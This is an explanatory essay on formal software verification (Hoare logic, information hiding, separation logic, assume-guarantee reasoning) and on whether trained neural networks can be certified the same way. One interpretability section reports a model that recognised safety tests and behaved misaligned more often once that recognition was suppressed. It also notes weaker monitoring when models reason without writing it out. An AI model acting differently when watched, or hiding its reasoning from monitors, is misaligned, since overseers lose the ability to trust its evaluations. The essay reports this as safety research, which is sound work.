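# Designed modularity and specifications as preconditions of software verification, and whether trained neural networks can meet them

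## What verification proves, and the argument about trained networks

Software verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires on every input, not just those tested. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Engineers have since proved entire compilers and operating-system kernels correct by dividing each program into parts, each with its own written specification and proof.

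The neural networks behind current AI systems are programs in the sense that a computer executes them, but nobody writes them line by line or specifies what their parts are for. Some researchers have still hoped to take such a network apart and certify it, citing software as a precedent. Others think the precedent fails because the properties that made software provable were built in during design. Judging between these views requires knowing what a proof about a program consists of.

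### A proof about three lines

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), borrowed the method of geometry, which starts from axioms and derives everything else by fixed rules. The basic statement in this method, now known as a Hoare triple, has the form {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of code, and P (the precondition) and Q (the postcondition) are conditions on its variables. The triple asserts that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Because a program that loops forever satisfies every triple, termination needs a separate proof.

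Here is a program that exchanges the values of x and y without using a third variable:

```
x := x + y
y := x - y
x := x - y
```

Let a and b stand for the starting values. The triple to prove has the precondition "x = a and y = b" and the postcondition "x = b and y = a". One rule is enough. For a condition to hold after the assignment x := E, the same condition with E written in place of x must hold before it. So the proof runs backwards from the end:

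- After the last line, the goal is x = b and y = a.
- Before the last line, that requires x − y = b and y = a.
- Before the middle line, replace y by x − y. This gives x − (x − y) = b and x − y = a, which simplifies to y = b and x − y = a.
- Before the opening line, replace x by x + y. This gives y = b and x = a.

That is the precondition, and the proof is complete. (On fixed-size integers that wrap around at the top of their range, the same algebra holds.)

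A test of this program would run it on 3 and 5 and check that the result is 5 and 3. The proof uses three substitutions to cover every pair of 64-bit integers. There are 2¹²⁸ such pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years.

However, the proof assumes that x and y are different places in memory, because the assignment rule treats them that way. If a programmer uses the same three lines to exchange entries i and j of a list, and i equals j, the first line doubles the entry, the second subtracts the entry from itself, and the original value is lost. A tester who never tries i = j will miss this error, but someone attempting the proof cannot complete it without adding "i ≠ j" to the precondition.

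To verify a loop, the prover looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at a given point of the program every time execution reaches it. Substituting backwards doesn't work when the number of passes is not known in advance. For example, a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, where n is not negative, might start with s = 0 and i = 0 and, as long as i < n, raise i by one and then add i to s. The invariant at the top of this loop is that s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. Both conditions hold at the start, when s and i are zero. Each pass preserves the first because i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, and the second because a pass runs only when i < n. When the loop stops, i equals n, so s = n(n + 1)/2.

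### Specifications, contracts and modules

The conditions P and Q together form a specification, a precise statement of what a program or part must do, given independently of how it does it. This independence is essential because if the specification were derived from the code, proving that the code meets it could never uncover a mistake. Specifications can also be wrong. Suppose the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because the specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. Reading the code would not reveal this omission.

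The specification of a single part is its contract, which states what must be true of the part's inputs and what the part then guarantees. The contract for exchanging two list entries requires that i ≠ j and guarantees that the two values change places. A programmer who calls this routine must ensure that i ≠ j, and can then rely on the guarantee without reading the three lines.

A module is a part of a system that people can understand, change or prove correct using only the contracts of the other parts. Its interface is everything the other parts may know about it or use. In a program of 1,000 parts where any part might interfere with any other, engineers have to consider 499,500 pairs. With contracts, they need one proof per part, plus a check at each place where one part calls another. What an interface leaves out matters a great deal, and engineers discuss this design question as information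 hiding.

### What training produces

A neural network performs a very large amount of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant. In the most common version, the neuron outputs this total if it is positive and zero otherwise: a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. The neurons' outputs on a particular input are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

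To train a network, developers choose a loss L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over many examples, and adjust the weights to lower it. Gradient descent moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. Repeating this over enough examples produces a network with a low loss.

A low loss is a weaker requirement than a Hoare triple, which covers every input that meets its precondition. A low average loss permits a disastrous answer on any single example and places no condition on inputs outside the examples being averaged. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The review describes a small transformer that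 learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might, and researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

That example had a specification, since everyone agrees what modular addition is, and only the design was missing. Nobody has a formal definition of the right answer for a network that has to recognise pedestrians. A hand-written program for the same task would lack a specification too.

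### Reading a network like a compiled program

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a network performs by studying its weights and activations. They have long described this as a kind of software reverse engineering. A programmer who has only the machine code compiled from a program's source code can often reconstruct a readable version. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues' 2021 proposal to do the same for transformers. They hoped to explain existing safety problems and perhaps to anticipate problems in powerful models not yet built.

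In this comparison, the weights correspond to the machine code and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. Features, the properties of the input that a network represents internally, correspond to the program's variables. Nelson Elhage, a software engineer by background, remarked on the blog Made of Bugs that anyone who has the model can step through it and read every weight and activation, so access is not the obstacle. Researchers lack the names and the algorithms.

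Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering, whether of an engine or a network, into three steps: decomposing the object, describing what its parts do, and checking the descriptions. For networks, even decomposition is hard. Machine code usually comes from source code that a person divided into functions, and much of that division survives compilation. But a network's obvious parts, its neurons and attention heads, often seem to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

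The boldest form of the ambition is called enumerative safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model and found none related to, say, deceiving the user, they could certify the model as free of deception on every input. That guarantee would be as broad as a proof's, so the list would have to be complete. A list of 99% of the features would leave the other 1% unchecked, and harmful behaviour might still come from a combination of features that each look harmless.

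Two leading laboratories have stepped back from full reverse engineering. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from that goal to problems on which it could measure progress. They wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach. One reason, which bears directly on enumerative safety, was the error in dictionary learning, the main technique for listing features. This technique trains a second network to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list. The sum does not quite match the original, and the team saw no sign of the error going away. Anything in that error is missing from the list. They also cited self-repair, in which other components partly compensate when an experimenter disables one, making the results harder to interpret.

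The team chose some of Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model for the new approach. Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations linked to that recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The result was clearly useful and required very little understanding of the model, but it came from a test and so guaranteed nothing about untried inputs. In an interview excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic prospect of "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

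Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed course too. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) describes the old agenda as "fully understanding the mechanisms" of models and the new one as work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's first reasons are more about urgency than feasibility. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may catch less. Real incidents of misbehaviour also need investigating.

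These decisions are weaker evidence about the software precedent than they may seem, because laboratories choose research by its expected benefit and may pass over a reachable goal that would take too long. Google DeepMind did not rule out that ambitious reverse engineering could work with more time and investment. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories, and would have done badly under a rule that work must prove useful within ten years.

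### Four premises

There is a more principled argument for pessimism, which would explain the slow progress and predict more of it. It has four premises.

1. **A proof needs a specification from outside the program.** The sorting example makes this close to a point of logic. It leaves open how much has to come from outside: "never prints a stored password" is a specification too, and far easier to write than "gives good advice".
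2. **Proofs of large programs scale only when engineers divide them at interfaces.** This is a claim about practice, and the word "only" makes it a strong one. A large program that somebody had proved correct in one piece would count against it.
3. **Usable interfaces come from design.** Here the argument generalises from software, where people designed nearly everything there is to observe. Such a sample says little about what other processes can produce.
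4. **Trained networks have neither.** Nobody specified them in full and nobody designed their internal interfaces. As a description of how developers make networks, that is hard to dispute. Whether it also describes what the networks contain depends on the premise about design.

If all four hold, the successes of software verification are no reason to expect that anyone can certify a large trained network in the same way. Proofs about networks small enough to analyze as a whole would still be possible, as would other kinds of evidence.

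### The case for finding modules, or training them in

The reply begins with the triple {P} C {Q}, which contains two conditions and a piece of code but no reference to an author. The earlier proof of the three-line exchange program would still hold if a random search had found the program. If a trained network contains parts with stable roles, researchers can look for those parts after training, write contracts for them and try to prove the contracts. There is some reason to expect such parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalise by sharing computation between cases, and a computation used in many cases is at least a candidate for a module. Where ordinary training does not produce modules, developers could change the training, for instance by adding a loss term that penalises tangled connections or by fixing the boundaries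 between parts beforehand.

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the change to better tools and more modern models. In the older image network InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. Ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share that did to 99–100%, with the same size and training data.

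According to this account, many neurons that appear to respond to unrelated things acquired those responses in small steps. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A second Goodfire study, which testingthewaters summarises, found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised the loss by only 2.9%.

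Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. If the percentages are roughly right, researchers can decompose a network starting from its own neurons, without first training a second network to imitate it. That would remove much of the difficulty that Google DeepMind described.

An account of what usually makes a neuron fire would not yet supply a contract, because it describes only typical behaviour. A contract has to state what the neuron guarantees on every permitted input and what the rest of the network may rely on. Dropping the weak activations raises the loss by 2.9%, so they matter little on average, but they may still decide the output on a particular input. A contract can allow for this kind of error only if its maximum size is known, and that cannot be worked out from an average.

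## How engineers divide software into modules

Before engineers can write a contract for each part of a program, they have to decide what the parts should be. In the early 1970s most programmers drew a flowchart and made each major step a module. David Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that this was almost always the wrong way to begin. He took an example that a good programmer could finish in a week or two and treated it as if it were a large project.

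### The keyword-in-context index

Before full-text search existed, libraries used keyword-in-context indexes so that readers could find a title by any of its important words. The program that produces such an index takes a list of lines and makes every "circular shift" of each one by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order. The line "Proofs need modules" has three shifts:

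1. Proofs need modules
2. need modules Proofs
3. modules Proofs need

The program prints them in the order 3, 2, 1.

The flowchart version has five modules. The input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word, the fixed-size unit in which the computer handles data. The circular shift module builds a table that gives, for each shift, the number of the original line and the memory address where the shift begins, so it doesn't copy the shifted lines. The alphabetizer produces a second table with the same entries in alphabetical order, the output module prints the result, and master control runs the other four in turn. The interfaces between the modules are memory formats, and the programmers have to agree on these formats before anyone can start.

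Parnas's version has six modules. A line storage module holds the text, which other modules can reach only by calling its functions. CHAR(r, w, c) returns character c of word w in line r, so CHAR(1, 2, 1) is "n". The circular shifter offers a similar function for the shifts. CSCHAR(2, 1, 1) is also "n", because the second shift starts with "need". The call works the same way whether the shifter has stored that shift or works out each character on demand. The alphabetizer offers ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order. ITH(1) is 3 because the third shift comes first. The other three modules are input, output and master control.

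Parnas named five decisions that were likely to change and traced which modules a programmer would have to edit in each version.

| Decision that changes | Modules to edit, flowchart version | Modules to edit, Parnas's version |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all lines in memory | 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | 5 | 1 |
| Indexing the shifts instead of copying them | 3 | 1 |
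| Alphabetizing the whole list at once | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 5 |

The counts of five are based on Parnas's remark that these changes affect every module. Garlan and Shaw write "almost all" in *An Introduction to Software Architecture*, which seems more accurate because master control does little except run the other modules. Leaving master control out of the counts lowers the total to 14.

Under Parnas's criterion, information hiding, engineers list the design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and give each one to a module that hides it from the other modules. Programmers call the hidden decision the module's secret. The secret of the line storage module is how the text is stored in memory, and the secret of the alphabetizer is when the sorting happens. Other programmers may read a module's code, as long as their own code doesn't depend on its secret.

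The two versions could compile to identical machine code. Parnas pointed this out and saw no contradiction, because people use machine code only to run a program and use other representations to understand and change it. A tool might even replace each call to CHAR with its body to save time, and then the boundary around line storage would no longer be visible in the running program. So someone who has only the machine code cannot always tell which design produced it.

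### Proving a fact once per operation

Parnas was mainly concerned with change, but hiding also makes proofs shorter. Work on data types connected hiding to proof. By late 1972, Barbara Liskov of MIT was dissatisfied with the papers on modularity, including her own, because they gave readers little help in finding modules. She recalls in *A History of CLU* (1992) that she noticed many of the modules in those papers defined data types. In *Programming with Abstract Data Types* (1974), Liskov and Zilles turned this observation into a proposal for programming languages.

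An abstract data type is a set of objects together with the operations on them. A program can inspect or change an object only by calling one of the operations. This rule is called encapsulation. The compiler for CLU, the language that Liskov's group built around abstract data types, enforced it by rejecting any program that tried to reach an object's stored data in another way.

Consider a list of numbers that a module keeps in ascending order in an array a[0], …, a[n−1]. It has four operations: create an empty list, insert a number, remove a number, and check whether the list contains a number. The invariant is a[0] ≤ a[1] ≤ … ≤ a[n−1]. Programmers call it a representation invariant, because it concerns how the module stores its data. The proof takes one step per operation:

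- **Create:** an empty list has no entries out of order.
- **Insert x:** the code finds the first entry greater than x, moves it and everything after it one place to the right, and puts x in the gap. If no entry is greater, x goes at the end. Everything before x is at most x, and everything after it is greater.
- **Remove x:** taking an entry out leaves the others in the same order.
- **Contains x:** this operation changes nothing.

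The invariant therefore holds whenever none of the operations is running, regardless of how often or in what order a program calls them. The proof would still have four steps if a program used the list in 500 places. The "contains" operation can rely on the invariant to search for x by repeatedly comparing it with the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot hold it. Searching a million entries this way takes about 20 comparisons.

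Without encapsulation, the proof fails. Suppose the array holds 2, 5, 7, 9, 12 and code elsewhere in the program overwrites the 7 with 20. A search for 9 now compares it with 20, discards the right half, and reports that 9 is absent. The search code is correct, so studying it would not reveal the fault. To rule out such faults, a programmer would have to check every line that might write to the array. As Liskov puts it, a compiler that enforces encapsulation in effect proves a global property of the program, and the rest of the reasoning can then be local.

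Liskov distinguishes between what is needed to verify a module and what is needed to replace its data structure. If outside code reads a module's sorted array, an engineer cannot swap the array for another structure without breaking that code. But reading cannot put the entries out of order, so the invariant that they are sorted still holds. For verification, it is enough that nothing outside the module can modify its data.

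Users of the list also need a specification, and it should not mention the array. It might state that "contains x" returns true exactly when the program has inserted x more times than it has successfully removed it. A technical report by Parnas (1971), with the same title as the 1972 paper, gives specifications of this kind for the index program. The one for line storage states which error routine runs if a caller asks for a line that does not exist, but not how the module packs characters. Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972) addressed the problem of proving that the stored data and the operations on it match such a specification. Proofs about the calling code can then use the specification alone.

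### Measuring how far a change can spread

Engineers often compare the modularity of real programs using a design structure matrix. It has one row and one column for each part, with a mark wherever the part in the row depends directly on the part in the column. Dependence can also be indirect. If A uses B and B uses C, a change to C may affect A. The propagation cost is the share of cells that represent a direct or indirect dependence, counting each part as dependent on itself.

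Four modules might form a chain in which A uses B, B uses C, and C uses D. In this matrix, "x" marks a direct dependence, "o" an indirect one, and "s" a module's dependence on itself.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | s | x | o | o |
| **B** | | s | x | o |
| **C** | | | s | x |
| **D** | | | | s |

Ten of the 16 cells have a mark, so the propagation cost is 62.5%. On average, a change to one module could affect 62.5% of the system, including the module itself. If A, B and C each used only D, the system would still have three direct dependences, but its propagation cost would be 7/16, or about 44%. Adding a dependence from D back to A in the original chain would raise the propagation cost to 100%, because every module could then affect every other.

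MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, applied such measures to the source files of two large programs, Linux and Mozilla. Linux is an open-source operating system, and Mozilla is a web browser that began as a proprietary product. Linux was significantly more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then reorganised their code to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the old one and Linux.

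The two products differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of open development, and MacCormack and colleagues call their results exploratory. Mozilla before and after the redesign is a better comparison because it is the same product. The redesign is good evidence that engineers can make a tangled program more modular after the fact, though Mozilla's engineers did so deliberately and could read the source code.

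Propagation cost can rank designs wrongly if the matrix records only which modules call which, as the index program shows. In the flowchart version, master control calls the other four modules, which communicate through shared memory and never call each other. The propagation cost is 9/25, or 36%. In Parnas's version, output calls the alphabetizer and the shifter, the alphabetizer calls the shifter, and both the shifter and the input module call line storage. With master control at the top, the propagation cost is 18/36, or 50%. The measure wrongly rates Parnas's version as less modular because it misses the shared formats in the flowchart version and counts a call through a narrow interface as if it exposed everything behind it.

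A matrix of design decisions avoids this problem. *Software Design Spaces* (Cai and Sullivan, 2004) gives a small example in which the algorithm of program B depends on the data structure of program A. Once the designers agree on an interface, the algorithm and the data structure both depend on the interface and not on each other. *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, 2001) used matrices to model Parnas's example and methods from financial option pricing to value the freedom to change the design later. The results agreed with Parnas's conclusions. But designers have to know the decisions before they can draw such a matrix, and Cai and Sullivan admit that it is often hard to say what a given mark in the matrix means or whether it should be there.

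### Leaks, cross-cutting concerns and foresight

Parnas found a design error in the improved version. The circular shifter's specification fixed the order in which the shifts appear, although no other module needed a fixed order. This ruled out a shifter that produces them in alphabetical order from the start, which would have left the alphabetizer with nothing to do.

Other leaks can invalidate proofs. Suppose the sorted list has an operation that returns all its entries and, to save time, it returns the internal array instead of a copy. The caller can now put the entries out of order without calling any of the list's operations, so the four-step proof no longer covers the program. Or suppose "insert" compares numbers by running a routine that the caller supplies. If that routine calls "contains" while "insert" is moving entries, the search may run on a list whose invariant is temporarily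 false.

Interfaces also fail to hide speed completely. A specification may omit how long an operation takes, but a program that calls the operation a million times will still run fast or slow depending on the hidden implementation. Mezini's *On Abstraction, Information Hiding and Crosscutting Modularity* cites Gregor Kiczales's criticism that users of a module often run into the issue its interface was meant to hide. Kiczales proposed a second interface through which users could influence the implementation.

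Some requirements, which programmers call cross-cutting concerns, belong to no single module. For example, a rule that the program must log every error, or check a user's permissions before every action, affects code almost everywhere. To make one of these concerns a module's secret, programmers would have to divide the program differently, which would scatter the code for something else.

The best division therefore depends on which changes engineers later need to make. Garlan and Shaw compared four designs for the index program on five criteria. The design with abstract data types did well on changes to data representation, on performance and on reuse. It did badly on changes to the overall order of processing and on added functions, such as leaving out shifts that begin with "a" or "and". A pipeline, in which each step passes its output to the next, handled both of those changes well and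 was also good for reuse, but it was almost impossible to adapt so that users could delete lines interactively. Each of these two designs did well on three of the five criteria, even though the pipeline has one module per processing step, the kind of division that Parnas warned against.

Parnas could make a good list of likely changes because the pressures were familiar. Cai and Sullivan express some of them as rules about input and memory size: storing text on disk is worth the effort only for large inputs, and leaving characters unpacked works only for small inputs and large memories. A designer who misjudges such pressures will hide the wrong decisions. The approach is popular, but its advantage over rival approaches is uncertain. Liskov believed that organising programs around data types works, but wrote in 1992 that no study had shown this convincingly and that no controlled experiment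 could.

### Secrets without a designer

A secret in Parnas's sense is a decision, and nobody decided how a trained network should represent anything internally. Liskov's test for independence avoids this problem because it requires only that another module meeting the same specification could replace the original without changes elsewhere. Under this test, a secret is anything inside a part that could be different without affecting the rest of the system. For example, whether the sorted list uses an array or a chain of linked entries is a secret if every operation returns the same answers either way.

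Networks can have differences of this kind. If later layers receive a part's activations a only through a weight matrix W, adding a vector v to a does not affect those layers when Wv = 0, since W(a + v) = Wa. But training does nothing to keep such a difference hidden. Gradient descent will strengthen a connection to another part's internal workings if this lowers the loss, whereas the CLU compiler would have rejected the equivalent line of code.

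Kästner, Apel and Ostermann's *The Road to Feature Modularity?* distinguishes cohesion, where related code sits together, from information hiding, which also needs an interface. A group of neurons that all serve one task would have cohesion, but that alone would not show information hiding. Like cohesion, Herbert Simon's near-decomposability can arise without a designer. In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other, so one part can still affect another.

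It is also harder to decide what the specification of such a part should include. Liskov objected to treating code as its own specification because code does not separate what is required from how the programmer happened to achieve it. Parnas could recognise the order of the shifts as incidental because the purpose of the index was known. In a network, later layers may depend on something just as incidental, and a replacement part would then have to reproduce it.

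A trained network is more likely to have parts that engineers can prove things about than parts they can replace. An invariant requires only a guarantee that nothing outside a part can modify its data. Like a Hoare triple, this guarantee does not depend on who or what produced the program. Researchers could in principle inspect a trained network's weights and connections to check whether a proposed part meets this guarantee. An interface that allows for future change takes foresight, so the premise that usable interfaces come from design is stronger for such interfaces than for those that only have to support a proof about a finished program.

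## How proofs about parts combine into a proof about the whole

An invariant protects one part's data, but engineers usually want to prove something about the whole program. The most direct way is to examine every state the program can reach, which a tool called a model checker does automatically. This becomes difficult when many parts run at the same time, because a system of n parts with k possible states each can be in up to kⁿ states.

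| | 2 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 states each** | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| **3 states each** | 9 | 243 | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion |
| **10 states each** | 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |

Researchers call this growth state explosion. At a billion states a second, a model checker would need about 3,000 years to check the last entry in the table. It would run out of memory much sooner, because it has to store the states it has already explored. Engineers therefore look for rules that let them prove something about each part separately and combine the results.

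### Calls and contracts

The simplest rule is the one behind contracts: a caller that meets a routine's precondition can rely on its postcondition.

For example, a program might rotate a list of three entries a, b, c by calling the exchange routine on positions 0 and 1, then on positions 1 and 2. The routine's contract requires two different positions, and both calls meet it. After the first call the list is b, a, c, and after the second it is b, c, a.

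But this proof assumes that entry 2 is still c after the first call, and the contract guarantees only that entries 0 and 1 change places. A routine that also set entry 2 to zero would meet the same contract. To close this gap, the contract needs a frame condition, which lists everything the routine may change. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how this works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write frame conditions next to the preconditions and postconditions, and Dafny checks them all.

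### The frame rule

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the frame condition into the triple itself. In this logic, {P} C {Q} also requires that C touch no existing memory except the cells that P describes. These cells are the code's footprint. The logic adds a new connective, written *. The condition P * R means that the memory divides into two pieces with no cell in common, where P is true of one piece and R is true of the other. The frame rule is then:

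from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P * R} C {Q * R}

The one restriction is that C must not assign to any variable that R mentions.

Suppose a command C writes 4 into the memory cell at address x, which holds 3. If we write x ↦ 3 for "the cell at x holds 3", the proof about C alone establishes {x ↦ 3} C {x ↦ 4}. If another cell y also holds 3, the frame rule gives {x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3} C {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}, where * means "and" but also requires the two cells to be separate. With an ordinary "and", this conclusion could be false, because x and y might be the same address and the write would then change both.

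The proof about C stays the same whether R describes one cell or a billion. Engineers can therefore prove a routine correct on the few cells it uses, its footprint, and reuse the proof in any larger program. Tools can also reason in reverse to infer a routine's footprint, using a technique called bi-abduction.

### Assumptions about other processes

These rules do not yet cover processes that share data while they run at the same time, because one process can act when another is halfway through its work. For such systems, engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning. The statement ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, the system also satisfies the property P. The basic rule has two steps:

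1. Prove ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: M₁ guarantees P under the assumption A.
2. Prove ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ guarantees A with no assumption at all.

M₂ makes A true in any surroundings, including a system that contains M₁. When A is true of such a system, M₁ guarantees P. M₁ and M₂ running together therefore satisfy P.

*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) illustrates the rule with a communication channel made of two processes, Input and Output. Input repeats the actions *input*, *send*, *ack* (for "acknowledge"). Output repeats *send*, *output*, *ack*. The processes perform *send* and *ack* together, and each performs its remaining action alone. The property to prove is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input.

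Input cannot guarantee this by itself. If an acknowledgement arrived before the output, Input would accept a second input too early. A suitable assumption has two states:

- **Idle:** an *ack* changes nothing, a *send* leads to the pending state, and no *output* can occur.
- **Pending:** only an *output* can occur, and it leads back to idle.

Step 1 checks Input under this assumption. Input performs *input* and then *send*, which puts the assumption in its pending state. Input needs an *ack* to continue, and none can come until an *output* has occurred. The next *input* therefore always follows exactly one *output*, as the property requires. Step 2 checks Output alone. Its *send* moves the assumption to pending, its *output* moves it back to idle, and its *ack* changes nothing, so Output never breaks the assumption. Since both steps succeed, the channel as a whole has the property.

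Dividing the channel saves no work, because the two processes together reach only four of their nine joint states, and step 1 alone also goes through four. Larger systems should benefit. Suppose a system has 20 parts with 10 states each, and engineers check each part under a five-state assumption and against a five-state guarantee. Each check covers about 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 combinations, so all 20 cover about 5,000, while the whole system could have 10²⁰ joint states. But if the assumption about the other 19 parts had to describe them in full, it could have 10¹⁹ states, and the saving would disappear.

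### When each part relies on the other

In the basic rule, M₂ needs no assumption. In many systems, though, each process works correctly only if the other does. Proving that M₁ guarantees G₁ if G₂ holds, and that M₂ guarantees G₂ if G₁ holds, is not enough to conclude that both hold, because the reasoning is circular.

This reasoning is unsound. Suppose x and y both start at 0. One process waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, while the other waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. Each variable eventually becomes 1 if the other does, but both processes wait forever, so neither variable changes.

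Now suppose that both variables start at 0, and that one process repeatedly copies y into x while the other repeatedly copies x into y. The claim this time is that both variables are always 0. The argument is just as circular, but the conclusion is true, and induction over time proves it. If both variables have been 0 up to some step, the next step can only copy a 0, so both remain 0.

The repair works when each guarantee holds for at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. Without that delay, even "always 0" can fail. If two wires only had to carry equal values at every moment, both could carry 1 forever, and each would still carry 0 whenever the other does. The induction also doesn't work for "eventually" in the example of the waiting processes, because there is no first moment at which "eventually" fails.

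In 1981, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a rule based on this kind of induction for processes that exchange messages. Cliff Jones's 1983 method is for processes that share memory. For each process, the engineer records which changes by other processes it can tolerate and which changes it may make itself.

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport later gave a general theorem for such cases. In *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, they use an example with one process that changes a variable a and another that changes b. Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor fits their conditions. One process replaces a by a − b when a > b, and the other replaces b by b − a when b > a. From 12 and 8, they reach 4 and 8, and then 4 and 4. A real implementation might read b, subtract, and store the result in separate steps, which is safe only if b does not change in the meantime.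 The proof has roughly three parts:

- The code of the a-process meets its specification if b does not change while a > b.
- The code of the b-process meets its specification if a does not change while b > a.
- The two specifications together imply both of these assumptions.

The theorem then implies that the two pieces of code together meet both specifications, without the assumptions. Nobody has to reason about both pieces of code at once. The a-process relies on only one fact about the b-process, and Abadi and Lamport expect the method to save more work in more complicated systems, where an assumption is much simpler than the other process's full specification.

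### Learning the assumptions

Someone still has to find the assumptions. Flanagan, Freund and Qadeer (2001), in *Thread-Modular Verification For Shared-Memory Programs*, left this to the programmer. Cobleigh and colleagues thought that the need for such human input had limited the practical impact of assume-guarantee reasoning, so they automated it with L*, a learning algorithm by Dana Angluin. L* works out an unknown finite-state machine by asking whether particular sequences of actions belong to it and by proposing complete machines for a "teacher" to accept or correct. Here, the machine is the assumption and a model checker acts as the teacher:

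1. The checker tries short sequences of actions on M₁ and reports which ones lead it to violate P. L* builds the smallest machine that fits the answers and proposes it as the assumption A.
2. The checker tests whether M₁ guarantees P under A. If not, A allows too much, and L* uses the counterexample to improve it.
3. The checker tests whether M₂ guarantees A. If so, the proof is complete. If not, the checker tries the offending sequence on M₁. A violation of P means that the system has a real bug. Otherwise A is too strict, and L* tries again.

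For the communication channel, the first assumption L* generated allowed sends and acknowledgements in any order but no outputs. The checker returned the counterexample *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input*, which has two inputs and no output. The second assumption passed both tests. It was the two-state assumption above plus an extra transition for two sends in a row, although Input never sends twice in a row.

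The process always ends, because each proposed assumption has more states than the last, and none has more than the weakest sufficient assumption. If that weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals.

Cobleigh and colleagues tried the method on two components of the control software for NASA's experimental K9 Mars rover. Checking them together involved 3,630 states and took 0.535 seconds. The largest check in the divided version involved only 464 states, but the whole process took 8.639 seconds, about 16 times as long. Both approaches showed that the property being checked was false.

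### How often division wins

One rover example could not show whether division generally helps. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tested this more broadly in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*. They took a set of systems and properties and tried every way of dividing each system into two groups of parts, using two different verifiers. They then increased the number of repeated parts to see whether the divided or the undivided check would fail first. Trying every grouping favored division, because an engineer would not normally know in advance which grouping is best, and a system with eight parts has 127 of them.

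Dividing systems into parts let the researchers verify larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. They called the results discouraging. The 2006 version of their study went further and said the findings raised doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning.

*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes the earlier study more favourably, although Cobleigh is an author of both papers. It reports that the study covered four properties of a simulated petrol station and nine of Chiron, a user-interface system, and that learning did better than whole-system checking for most of them. The two accounts may be compatible, because learning can use less memory on systems that both methods can handle without being able to check much larger ones.

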